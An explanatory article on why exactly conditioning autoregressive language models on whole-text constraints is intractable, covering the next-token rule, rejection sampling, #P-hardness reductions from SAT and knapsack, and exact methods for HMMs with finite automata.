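# Conditioning autoregressive language models on global constraints: why it is intractable and how it is approximated

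## What does it mean to condition a language model on a property of the whole text?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Conditioning the model on a property means sampling only from the texts that have the property, while keeping their relative probabilities the same. This is easy when the property is that the text begins with certain words, because generation can start from those words. A property of the whole text is hard to condition on because the model writes from left to right, so it generates the early words before the property can be checked.

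Most language models are autoregressive. They work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and for any run of earlier tokens they give a probability for each possible next token. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x₁x₂…xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". A special token marks the end of the text, so a single distribution covers texts of every length. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time, appending each to the text, until it draws the end token. This takes little computation, since a text of 500 tokens needs only 500 evaluations of the model.

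Many ordinary requests concern the whole text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) gives examples from verse, such as a line of exactly twelve syllables or a last word that rhymes with "time". It also discusses infilling, where the model must fill a blank so that the text fits the fixed words on both sides. Constraints in software are stricter. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers database queries that must be valid SQL and function calls that must fit a JSON schema, a template for structured data. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes generating test files for the database engine SQLite. Each file must obey a grammar, and the collection must be varied enough to exercise many paths through the engine.

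### The target distribution

A global constraint is a yes-or-no property that one checks on the complete text. Take a base model p, and let φ(x) be 1 if the text x meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. The target distribution is then

g(x) = p(x) × φ(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x) × φ(x) over all texts x.

Conditioning sets the probability of every invalid text to zero and multiplies the probability of every valid text by the same factor, 1/Z. The normalising constant Z is the total probability that the base model assigns to valid texts, which is also the chance that a text sampled from it without guidance is valid.

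Conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid text by the same factor, so the ratios between those probabilities don't change. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) illustrates this with two sentences about where people first grew potatoes. If the base model makes the sentence naming South America a hundred times as likely as the one naming Africa, and both meet the constraint, the target distribution keeps that ratio. A program that always printed the same valid sentence would also satisfy the constraint, but it would discard everything else the base model had learned.

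The prompt counts as part of the base model here, so each prompt has its own target distribution and its own Z. Writing the requirement into the prompt therefore changes the target distribution. Kim and colleagues tested this approach with Gemma-2B, a small open model, on 30-token texts that had to contain the string "amazing". In samples from the original target distribution, the word appeared about equally often at every position. When they prompted for the word and discarded the failures, the remaining texts were valid but came from a different distribution, in which the word clustered near the beginning and the texts were more alike.

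Some requirements can be met to a greater or lesser degree, so a potential generalises a constraint by letting φ(x) be any non-negative score of the complete text. The formula for g is unchanged, and Z becomes the average potential of the base model's texts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) covers several tasks in this way. The potential can come from a model of human preferences, a verifier that scores a chain of reasoning, or a detector of harmful output when testers want to see a model's worst behaviour. For a numerical reward r(x), *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard choice φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β). The temperature β sets how much the reward counts, since increasing a text's reward by β multiplies its potential by about 2.7. The resulting g maximises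 the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for diverging from the base model. Training with human feedback commonly aims at the same distribution.

### The exact next-token rule

The base model produces text one token at a time, and we would like to sample from the target g in the same way. This requires g's next-token probabilities, which follow in two steps from the definition of conditional probability.

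Let u be the text so far, and let c(u) be its completion probability: the chance that the base model, continuing from u, ends with a text that meets the constraint. The target's probability for the next token a is the chance that a comes next, given u and given that the finished text is valid. This equals the chance that a comes next and the text ends up valid, divided by the chance that the text ends up valid at all. The numerator is p(a | u) × c(ua), where ua is the prefix with a appended, and the denominator is c(u). So

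g(a | u) = p(a | u) × c(ua) / c(u)

The conditional probability of a token is the base model's probability for it, multiplied by the completion probability c after the token and divided by c before it. When these conditional probabilities are multiplied over a whole valid text x, the intermediate values of c cancel, leaving p(x) times the last c divided by the first. The last c is 1 because the text is finished and valid, and the first is Z, the completion probability of the empty text. The product is therefore p(x)/Z, which is the correct conditional probability of the text.

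The base model gives p(a | u). The denominator c(u) is the average of c(ua) over the next tokens a, weighted by p(a | u), so it only rescales the probabilities to sum to one and doesn't have to be computed separately. The only missing quantity is the completion probability c(ua) for each candidate token, which is needed only up to a factor common to all candidates. If a potential replaces the constraint, c(u) becomes the expected potential of the finished text, and the same rule applies.

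This quantity has several names. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it expected future grammaticality in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls it the survival probability and identifies the rule as a case of Doob's h-transform, a construction from the theory of random processes. Rohatgi and colleagues call it the value function, as in reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues call it the optimal twist function.

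The completion probability is a sum over every way the text could continue. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations. A program can sometimes compute a sum that large by breaking it into small pieces, each computed once and reused. Park and colleagues point out that this generally fails here because, although a grammar does break into such pieces, the network's probability for the last token can depend on all the tokens before it.

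### A worked example with five bits

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from Park and colleagues that can be solved by hand. The base model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1, so Z, the total probability of the valid strings, is 17/32.

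After a first 0, only one of the sixteen possible continuations is valid, so the completion probability is 1/16. After a first 1, all sixteen are valid, so the probability is 1.

| First bit | Base probability | Completion probability after it | Product | Product divided by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 |

The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore 1/17, as expected when only one of seventeen equally likely valid strings starts with 0. After that first 0, the completion probability doubles with each further 0, from 1/16 to 1/8 and so on, which offsets the base probability of 1/2 and makes each next 0 certain. After a first bit of 1, the remaining bits are still fair coin flips. Token masking, the common practice of blocking only tokens after which no valid text is possible, would leave the probability of starting with 0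 at 1/2, because both first bits can still lead to a valid string.

### Rejection sampling and its cost

Rejection sampling samples exactly from the target without using completion probabilities. It draws whole texts from the base model, discards the invalid ones and returns the first valid one. A single draw yields a particular valid text x with probability p(x) and any valid text with probability Z, so an accepted draw is x with probability p(x)/Z.

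Rejection sampling needs 1/Z draws on average for each text it keeps, and no fixed number of draws guarantees a success. In the five-bit example, the average is fewer than two. If Z is one in a million, the average is a million complete texts, and after a million draws there is still a 37% chance of having kept none.

Measured values of Z are often small even for modest requirements. Kim and colleagues found that about one Gemma-2B text in 435 contained "amazing". In their other test, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories had to get from a gloomy opening to a clearly happy last sentence, and did so about once in 200 tries. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a grammar that only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied. Parys and colleagues put the acceptance rate below 1% in many structured domains. At rates like these, sampling until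 a text qualifies takes a lot of computation, but it is still practical if one needs only a few texts. It becomes impractical when requirements pile up or texts grow long, because Z can shrink exponentially with length.

Rejection sampling also works for potentials if each draw x is accepted with probability proportional to φ(x). Rohatgi and colleagues explain that the expected number of draws then depends on the largest ratio g(x)/p(x) over all texts, which for a yes-or-no constraint is again 1/Z. They compare this with rejecting one token at a time, which is possible given the exact completion probabilities, and show that rejecting whole texts can take exponentially longer. For example, if a model writes 30 fair bits and the constraint is that all of them are 1, rejecting whole texts takes about a billion draws of 30 bits each on average, while rejecting single bits takes two tries per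 bit, or about 60 in all.

### Measuring the distance to the target

Faster methods usually give up exactness, and papers mostly measure the resulting error with total variation distance or KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.01, the probability that a yes-or-no test of a single text comes out "yes" differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions. KL divergence is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero only if the distributions are equal, and its value depends on which one comes first.

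For the five bits, the total variation distance between the base model and the target is 15/32, which is the probability that the base model produces an invalid string. The KL divergence from target to base is log(32/17), or about 0.63 with natural logarithms. The divergence from base to target is infinite, because the base model produces strings to which the target assigns zero probability.

The value log(32/17) is an instance of a general result. Kim and colleagues show that the KL divergence from target to base always equals log(1/Z), where 1/Z is the average number of draws in rejection sampling. They also show that any other distribution that produces only valid texts has a larger divergence from the base model, equal to log(1/Z) plus its divergence from the target. The target distribution is therefore the smallest change to the base model, measured by KL divergence, that guarantees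 the constraint.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"Generating text under a constraint" can mean at least four things, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

Finding one valid text is often enough for a single request, and it can be trivial. For example, any five-bit string that starts with 1 is valid.

Finding the most likely valid text is an optimisation problem, and its answer can be quite different from a typical sample. If a model generates 100 bits, each independently 1 with probability 0.6, the most likely text is all 1s, but nearly all its samples contain around sixty 1s.

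A fast routine for computing Z would also let us sample text exactly. The completion probability of a prefix is the Z of the problem that starts from that prefix, so at every step we could run the routine on the prefix extended by each candidate token and use the results in the next-token rule.

Conditioning means sampling in the right proportions. The proportions matter most when someone needs many texts, as with the SQLite test files, or wants to know how often a model's valid outputs have some further feature. Rohatgi and colleagues also give an example in which a method built for sampling reaches higher rewards than one built to maximise them.

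Complexity theory sorts such tasks by how the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. The standard example is deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

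The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as finding how many settings of the variables make a formula true. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P. It is therefore also at least as hard as every NP problem, because anyone who can count the solutions can tell whether there are any.

When all texts are equally likely, as with the five bits, Z is the number of valid texts divided by the number of all texts, so computing it means counting the valid texts. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, note that such counting can be #P-hard even for constraints that a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) can check. An NFA is a very simple machine that reads the text once, token by token, with a finite set of internal states and sometimes several permitted moves at once.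 Pachet and Roy prove that for autoregressive models in general, computing Z exactly is #P-hard even when the only constraint is that the text has a given length.

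## Why is exact conditioning intractable in general?

Pachet and Roy prove that computing Z is #P-hard by turning a logical formula into a small language model. The number of ways to make the formula true can be calculated from the probability that the model generates a text of a certain length. A fast method for computing such probabilities could therefore be used to count the solutions of any formula quickly.

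Pachet and Roy's theorem has to cover a whole class of models, because there are only finitely many questions about one fixed model with a fixed length limit, and a vast table could hold all the answers. They therefore make the model part of the input. They require its description to be reasonably short and each next-token probability to be computable exactly, as a fraction, in polynomial time. Ordinary sampling from any model in the class is therefore fast.

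### A language model built from a formula

Each formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or", and the formula is true if every clause is true. An assignment sets each variable to 1 (true) or 0 (false), and satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true.

For a formula with m variables, Pachet and Roy build a model with five tokens: 0, 1, two filler symbols and the end token.

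1. For the first m steps it writes fair random bits. The first bit is the value of the first variable, and so on, so the m bits together are a random assignment.
2. At step m+1 it checks the assignment against the formula, clause by clause. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes the end token.
3. If not, it writes one of the two filler symbols, each with probability 1/2, and then the end token.

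Counting the end token, a text has m+1 tokens if its bits satisfy the formula and m+2 tokens if they don't. Now condition the model on length m+1. Each particular assignment comes up with probability 1/2ᵐ, and the valid texts are exactly the satisfying assignments followed by the end token, so

Z = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ᵐ

Multiplying Z by 2ᵐ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Counting these is the standard #P-hard problem, so computing Z is #P-hard too.

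The formula (v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₃) has three variables and eight assignments. If v₁ is 0, the first clause forces v₂ to be 1 and v₃ is free. If v₁ is 1, the second clause forces v₃ to be 1 and v₂ is free.

| First two bits | Third bits that satisfy the formula | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | 0 |
| 01 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1/2 |

Four of the eight assignments (010, 011, 101 and 111) satisfy the formula, so Z is 1/2. Eight assignments are easy to check by hand, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no known method counts the satisfying ones in polynomial time for every formula.

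Checking the constraint only requires counting tokens, so the difficulty comes entirely from the model, whose output at step m+1 depends jointly on all m earlier bits. If each output depended only on a bounded summary of the earlier tokens, dynamic programming could compute Z for such a constraint.

### Likeliest texts, syllable counts and infilling

The two filler symbols are there for a different theorem, about finding the most likely text. A satisfying assignment yields one text with probability 1/2ᵐ, while a failing assignment yields two texts, one for each filler symbol, with half that probability each. In the example, four texts have probability 1/8 and eight have probability 1/16. If a satisfying assignment exists, the most likely text therefore contains one, so finding the most likely text is NP-hard even without a constraint. It remains NP-hard if the constraint specifies which tokens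 are allowed at each position.

Computing the total probability of lines with a given syllable count is #P-hard because the problem includes the length constraint as a special case. A syllable constraint assigns each token a number of syllables and fixes the total, so when every token has one syllable, it fixes the number of tokens.

For infilling, Pachet and Roy take a text with an empty beginning, the end token as its fixed ending, and a prescribed total length. Only the length constrains the text, because every complete text ends in the end token anyway. We can make the ending the constraint instead by changing the model to write "love" before the end token if its bits satisfy the formula, and "hate" if they don't. All texts then have the same length, and the probability that a text ends in "love" is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of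 Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) uses the same constraint as its example of one whose probability is intractable to compute under an autoregressive model.

### From computing Z to drawing samples

These theorems are about computing probabilities, but conditioning only requires samples. Pachet and Roy connect the two by observing that exact sampling needs completion probabilities, which are #P-hard to compute. That is true of a sampler that computes each token's conditional probability before choosing the token. Rejection sampling doesn't compute these probabilities, so the observation alone doesn't prove that sampling is hard.

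Z can be #P-hard to compute even when exact sampling is easy. For example, any formula F with m variables can be extended to "v₀ or F", where v₀ is a new variable. (Adding v₀ to every clause of F puts the new formula in the required form.) Half of all assignments have v₀ = 1 and therefore satisfy the new formula, so Z is at least 1/2 and rejection sampling needs at most two draws on average. But Z = 1/2 + N/2ᵐ⁺¹, where N is the number of solutions of F, so computing Z exactly is as hard as computing N.

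Sampling is hard in general. Suppose a program could take any model in Pachet and Roy's class, together with a length, and return an exact sample from the target distribution in polynomial time. We build the model for a formula, request a sample of length m+1, and read its first m bits. If the formula is satisfiable, every valid text contains a satisfying assignment, so these bits give us one. If it is not, Z is zero and there is no target distribution, so the program may return nonsense or never stop. We therefore stop the program at its time limit and check any output against the formula, which is fast. The check succeeds exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Since any NP problem can be translated into a question of this form, every NP problem would have a fast randomised algorithm.

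The sampler doesn't have to be accurate. If its distribution were within total variation distance 0.9 of the target, a very poor approximation, each output would still be valid with probability at least 0.1. The probability that fifty independent runs would all fail to produce a valid output is then at most about 0.5%.

With a small change, the construction also works for models that give every token at least a tiny probability, as real language models usually do, so that Z is never quite zero. After a failing assignment, the model gives the end token at step m+1 probability 1/2²ᵐ instead of zero. All the failing assignments together then add at most 1/2²ᵐ to Z, while a single satisfying assignment adds 1/2ᵐ. If a satisfying assignment exists, the target distribution still puts nearly all its probability on the satisfying ones, so a sampler would still find one.

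### The assumption behind the argument

The conclusion that no fast general sampler exists depends on the assumption that some NP problems have no fast randomised algorithm. This assumption is formally a little stronger than P ≠ NP, but most theorists expect both to be true.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reaffirms a long-held belief that P ≠ NP and doubts that people or machines will prove it soon. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. Aaronson had lowered it from 97% to 95% after one AI result that autumn, then raised it by a point after another.

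Aaronson raised his estimate because of a proof of Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The conjecture is that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent, a certain sum of exponentially many products.

For decades researchers worked with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that deciding whether a formula with three variables per clause is satisfiable takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. The method in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, so it would compute Z for the models that Pachet and Roy build from such formulas.

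The gain is very small, however. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent in the new running times as n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor. This grows only slightly more slowly than n, so the running times are still far from polynomial. The paper proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture from 1990 that the new algorithms do not refute. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve satisfiability in time 2 to the power L¹⁻ᵋ, where L is the length of the formula and ε is any fixed positive number. If the version for randomised algorithms is true, a general exact sampler needs nearly exponential time in the worst case.

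The new algorithms make no practical difference yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that even the faster of the two versions tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Sampling may be much easier than exact counting

A fast way to compute Z would give exact sampling through the next-token rule. Sampling can also be used to compute Z, but only approximately. The classic treatment is *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986).

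By the definition of the target, Z = p(x)/g(x) for any valid text x, so Z can be computed from the two probabilities of a single valid text. The base model gives p(x), and g(x) can be estimated by sampling. One draws many samples from the target and records the most common first token and its share of the samples. One then draws samples from the target given that token, records the most common second token and its share, and continues to the end of the text. The recorded tokens form x, and the product of their shares estimates g(x).

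In the three-variable example, suppose this procedure picks the text 111. Half the valid texts start with 1, half of those continue with another 1, and all of those end in a third 1, so g(x) is 1/4. The base model gives 111 a probability of 1/8, so Z = (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2, as before.

The errors in the shares multiply, so for a text of n tokens, each share must be estimated to within roughly 1/n of the acceptable overall relative error. A polynomial number of samples achieves this. According to the lecture notes *Sampling Counting*, approximate counting and approximate sampling are equivalent, but being able to sample does not imply being able to count exactly.

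An NP oracle, a subroutine that answers any question in NP in a single step, helps show how large this gap is. With it, a randomised algorithm can sample solutions to an NP problem exactly uniformly in polynomial time. Jerrum and colleagues used a stronger oracle, and later work needed only an NP oracle. The result applies to language models because a sampled text is a function of the random bits that the sampling program used. Picking uniformly among the strings of random bits that lead to valid texts therefore produces the target distribution, in which each valid text's probability is proportional to its base probability. This requires a constraint that a program can check quickly, and next-token probabilities that a limited number of random bits can produce exactly.

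So exact sampling is NP-hard, but an NP oracle would be enough to do it. Exact counting is probably much harder. If an NP oracle were enough for that too, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly powerful complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to one of its lower levels, which few theorists expect. Calling conditioning #P-hard without specifying the task is therefore misleading, because the #P-hardness applies to computing Z.

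### What approximation can and cannot do

Estimating Z to within a fixed additive error, such as 0.01, is easy. The estimate is the fraction of valid texts in a sample drawn from the base model. About 18,500 texts are enough to get within 0.01 of Z with 95% confidence, whatever the model, constraint or text length.

Such an estimate is of little use for conditioning when Z is small. Suppose two candidate tokens have equal base probabilities but completion probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. The target distribution prefers the first by a factor of a thousand. Estimates with an additive error of 0.01 will almost certainly both be zero, so they give no reason to prefer either token.

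The next-token rule depends on ratios, so estimates of Z must have a multiplicative guarantee, such as lying between half and twice the true value. An estimate within any multiplicative factor of Z must be zero when Z is zero and positive when Z is positive. For Pachet and Roy's models, such an estimate would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable, so approximating Z within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. In the repaired construction, where Z is never zero, Z is 1/2²ᵐ if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2ᵐ if it is satisfiable. Any estimate accurate to within a factor smaller than 2ᵐᐟ² is enough to distinguish the two cases.

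Even so, multiplicative approximation is the useful goal. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty et al. (2019) compare several relaxations of exact counting and argue that only multiplicative approximation, with a small allowed chance of failure, provably makes the problem easier for an algorithm with an NP oracle. This is of some practical use because SAT solvers, which are programs that solve large satisfiability problems, can often stand in for the oracle.

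### When the constraint is the hard part

In Pachet and Roy's construction, the constraint is trivial and the model is complicated. The difficulty can also come from the constraint. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a hardness theorem in which the model can be as simple as a sequence of fair coin flips.

Exact conditioning is intractable in general because it can require solving the knapsack problem. In this problem, each of D positions has a whole-number weight, and a string of D bits is valid if the weights at the positions with a 1 add up to a given total. With the weights 3, 5, 8 and 9 and a total of 17, the valid strings are 0011 (8 + 9) and 1101 (3 + 5 + 9). Checking a string only requires adding the selected weights, but finding a valid one is NP-hard in general. This is true even if the model gives every string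 positive probability, because the algorithm still has to find one with the right total.

A knapsack constraint is hard only when its weights are very large numbers. If they are small, a program can tabulate which running totals are reachable after each position, and the problem becomes easy. A syllable count is a knapsack constraint with small weights, so the language model must be what makes exact conditioning on metre intractable.

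*Constrained Decoding with Arbitrary Constraints is NP-hard* (Geng, 2024) encodes a Boolean formula directly in the constraint. Each bit of the text is a variable, and each clause is a condition on three positions. The construction works for any model that can write 0s and 1s. Learned constraints, such as those used to control toxicity or politeness, can also make exact calculation intractable. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this happens even when the classifier that judges the text is a single artificial neuron.

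In the knapsack and clause examples, even finding one valid text is hard, but sampling can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Suppose some pairs among n people refuse to be in the same room, and call a guest list valid if it contains no such pair. The empty list is always valid, but finding the longest valid list is NP-hard.

A guest list can be encoded as bits, with 2n positions for each of the n people, where a person is invited if at least one of their positions holds a 1. The model generates fair bits, and the constraint forbids inviting two people who refuse to meet. Longer lists have far more encodings than shorter ones, because "invited" can be written in many ways and "not invited" in only one. With 20 people, each extra guest multiplies the number of encodings by about a trillion, while there are only about a million lists in total. Nearly every valid string therefore encodes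 a list of the greatest possible length, so sampling from the target, even roughly, would solve the NP-hard problem. A rough multiplicative estimate of Z would also solve it, because it would determine the length of the longest list.

*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993; full version 1996) showed that counting a formula's satisfying assignments is intractable even for restricted kinds of formula, including some where finding a satisfying assignment is easy. For most of these restricted kinds, approximating the count is also intractable. The paper identified some classes of formula that do allow efficient counting.

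### A model that can only be queried

Botta and colleagues prove a second theorem that does not depend on whether P equals NP. It applies to algorithms that can access the model only by submitting prefixes and receiving sampled next tokens.

The constraint is that a string of D bits contains an even number of 1s. The model contains a secret string of D−1 bits. It generates its first D−1 bits at random, then sets the last bit to make the total number of 1s even if those bits match the secret, and odd otherwise. Only one string therefore both meets the constraint and has positive probability under the model. A string of D zeros meets the constraint, but the model never generates it unless the secret is all zeros.

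A short prefix reveals nothing about the secret, since the reply is a fair coin flip whatever the secret is. A prefix of D−1 bits reveals only whether it is the secret. The algorithm can therefore do no better than try the 2ᴰ⁻¹ candidates one by one. Botta and colleagues state the bound as 2ᴰ⁻¹ expected queries, but their proof averages over all possible secrets, which gives about half that number because a search without repeats finds the secret halfway through on average. For D = 41, the halved bound is still about 550 billion queries.

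They also study process verifiers, which here are programs that check whether a prefix can be extended to a string that meets the constraint. A perfect verifier makes the knapsack task easy, because one can build a valid string bit by bit with at most 2D checks. A verifier based only on the constraint is useless in the parity task, because every string of fewer than D bits can be extended to one with an even number of 1s. The verifier would also need information about which strings the model can produce, and that information is hidden in the model.

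The theorem doesn't apply to someone who has the model's weights, because they can inspect the weights as well as run the model. Someone using a commercial model over the internet is closer to the situation the theorem covers. Botta and colleagues think the obstacle is plausible in practice because language models behave unpredictably on rare texts, and long texts give them more chances to encounter one. Still, a model that behaves like a combination lock is an extreme case, and the theorem doesn't establish how close ordinary models come to it.

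### The older problem of inference in Bayesian networks

The difficulty of conditioning on the end of a process was already known from work on Bayesian networks, a central tool of AI well before neural language models. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule that gives the probability of each variable's values once the variables pointing to it are known. For example, a doctor's network might have arrows from diseases to symptoms. Sampling in the direction of the arrows is easy, because one picks the diseases first and then the symptoms. But doctors usually need to reason in the opposite direction, from observed symptoms to the probability of each disease.

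A formula can be encoded in such a network. Each variable is a fair coin flip at the top, each clause has a node that is true when the clause is satisfied, and a final node is true when all the clauses are. The probability that the final node is true is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, the same expression as in Pachet and Roy's theorem. Roth treated inference in these networks and several other forms of approximate reasoning as problems of counting satisfying assignments, so the hardness of counting applies to all of them.

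An autoregressive language model is a Bayesian network in which each token has arrows from all the earlier tokens and a neural network supplies the probabilities. Conditioning on how a text ends means working against the direction of the arrows, unlike conditioning on how it begins. In Pachet and Roy's model, the end token at step m+1 serves as the last node. They describe their contribution as elementary, which seems fair, but it is useful because it makes the step from networks to language models explicit and shows that a constraint as simple as length is enough to make exact conditioning intractable. Ahmed and colleagues simply cite Roth for the difficulty of computing the probability that a text ends in "love".

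### What this means for an ordinary prompt

All the NP-hardness and #P-hardness results here are about worst cases. If the usual assumptions hold, no fast method works for every model and every constraint. A particular request, such as asking a particular model for a twelve-syllable line about the sea, may still be easy. Rejection sampling works when valid texts are common enough, despite these results.

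Fortnow makes a similar remark on the blog Computational Complexity, that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. The proofs use hard language models built around a formula, and nobody has shown that training on ordinary text produces models whose completion probabilities are similarly hard to estimate. In principle, though, a prompt can create a hard case for an ordinary model. The prompt could give a capable model a formula and instruct it to write a random assignment, followed by "yes" if the assignment satisfies the formula and "no" otherwise. If the model follows the instructions reliably, conditioning on a final "yes" requires finding a satisfying assignment. Few users will do this, but a method for exact conditioning on all prompts would have to handle it.

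Pachet and Roy's practical claims go somewhat further than their theorems. They note that language models often miss a requested metre by one syllable, and call such failures consistent with their results. They are, but this is weak evidence for the theorems, because a model asked for twelve syllables may just count syllables badly. A model that always got the metre right wouldn't contradict the theorems either, since it could still write valid lines in the wrong proportions. Pachet and Roy also conclude that constrained uses of language models generally give biased probabilities and incomplete coverage of the valid texts. The theorems rule out a fast exact method that works in all cases, but they don't establish how large the bias is in any particular case. That depends on the model, the constraint and the sampling method, so it has to be measured or bounded case by case.

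## Which models and constraints allow exact conditioning?

Exact conditioning is practical when completion probabilities can be computed quickly or when the sampler doesn't need them. The sampler doesn't need them when the constraint fixes a prefix, and Pachet and Roy extend this to any constraint that depends only on a bounded number of opening tokens. It also doesn't need them when the model satisfies the constraint often enough for rejection sampling to be practical. In all other cases, the sampler has to sum over the possible continuations, and whether it can do so quickly depends mainly on how much of the earlier text affects the model's next-token probabilities.

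### Working backwards through a model with few states

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. For example, a chain might generate four bits, where the first is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each later bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The constraint is that the last bit is 1.

The calculation works backward from position 4, where the completion probability is 1 if the bit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. At position 3, a 1 leads to a final 1 with probability 0.9, and a 0 does so with probability 0.1. At position 2, a 1 can be followed by another 1 or by a 0, so its completion probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the same way, the completion probability of a 1 at position 1 is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756.

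| Position | Completion probability if the bit there is 1 | If it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.244 |

Z is the average of the two values at position 1, (0.756 + 0.244) / 2 = 0.5. The next-token rule now gives exact samples. The first bit is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.756 / 0.5 = 0.756. If the first bit is 0, the conditioned chain switches to 1 at the next step with probability 0.1 × 0.82 / 0.244, or about 0.34, compared with 0.1 in the base chain. If the second bit is also 0, the probability of switching rises to 0.5, and if the third is 0 too, the switch is certain.

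This method is backward dynamic programming. For 100 bits there are 2⁹⁹ valid strings, but filling the table takes about 400 multiplications, four per step. In general, the number of multiplications grows with the length of the text times the square of the number of states.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is more flexible. It moves between hidden states like a Markov chain, and at each step it draws a token from the current state's probability distribution. The text shows only the tokens, so the prefix determines a probability for each hidden state rather than the state itself. The forward algorithm updates these probabilities after every token. The completion probability of a prefix is the average of the hidden states' completion probabilities, weighted by each state's probability given the prefix. The backward table doesn't depend on the prefix, so a program can compute it once, before generation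 starts.

### Adding a finite automaton

When a constraint depends on more than the last token, the table must also record the text's progress towards meeting it. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has exactly one move from each state for each token, can track this progress. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requiring a text to contain "gets cold". Three states are enough: the phrase has already occurred, it has not occurred but the last word was "gets", or neither.

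Suppose the four-bit chain must instead produce an even number of 1s. The automaton has two states, even and odd, and the chain has two, so the combined system has four. Working backwards over these four states gives a completion probability of 0.82 after either first bit, so Z is 0.82. Botta and colleagues used the same constraint in their theorem about a model with a secret string, where meeting it took exponentially many queries. The constraint is easy to condition on here because the chain's next bit depends on only one earlier bit, rather than all of them.

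For an HMM with h hidden states, a DFA with m edges and a text of n tokens, Zhang and colleagues show that sampling takes time proportional to n × m × h². An edge is a move between two automaton states, together with all the tokens that cause it. In symbols, let C(t, z, s) be the completion probability after t tokens in hidden state z and automaton state s. Then

C(t, z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(x | z′) × C(t+1, z′, s′),

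where the sum runs over all next hidden states z′ and all tokens x, and s′ is the automaton state that x leads to. At the end of the text, C is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

DFAs can express many practical constraints, including keywords, forbidden phrases, word counts and syllable counts, as well as combinations of these using "and", "or" and "not". For texts of bounded length they can express any constraint, but the automaton may be enormous. Even requiring several keywords in any order means recording which have appeared, and each extra keyword doubles the number of combinations.

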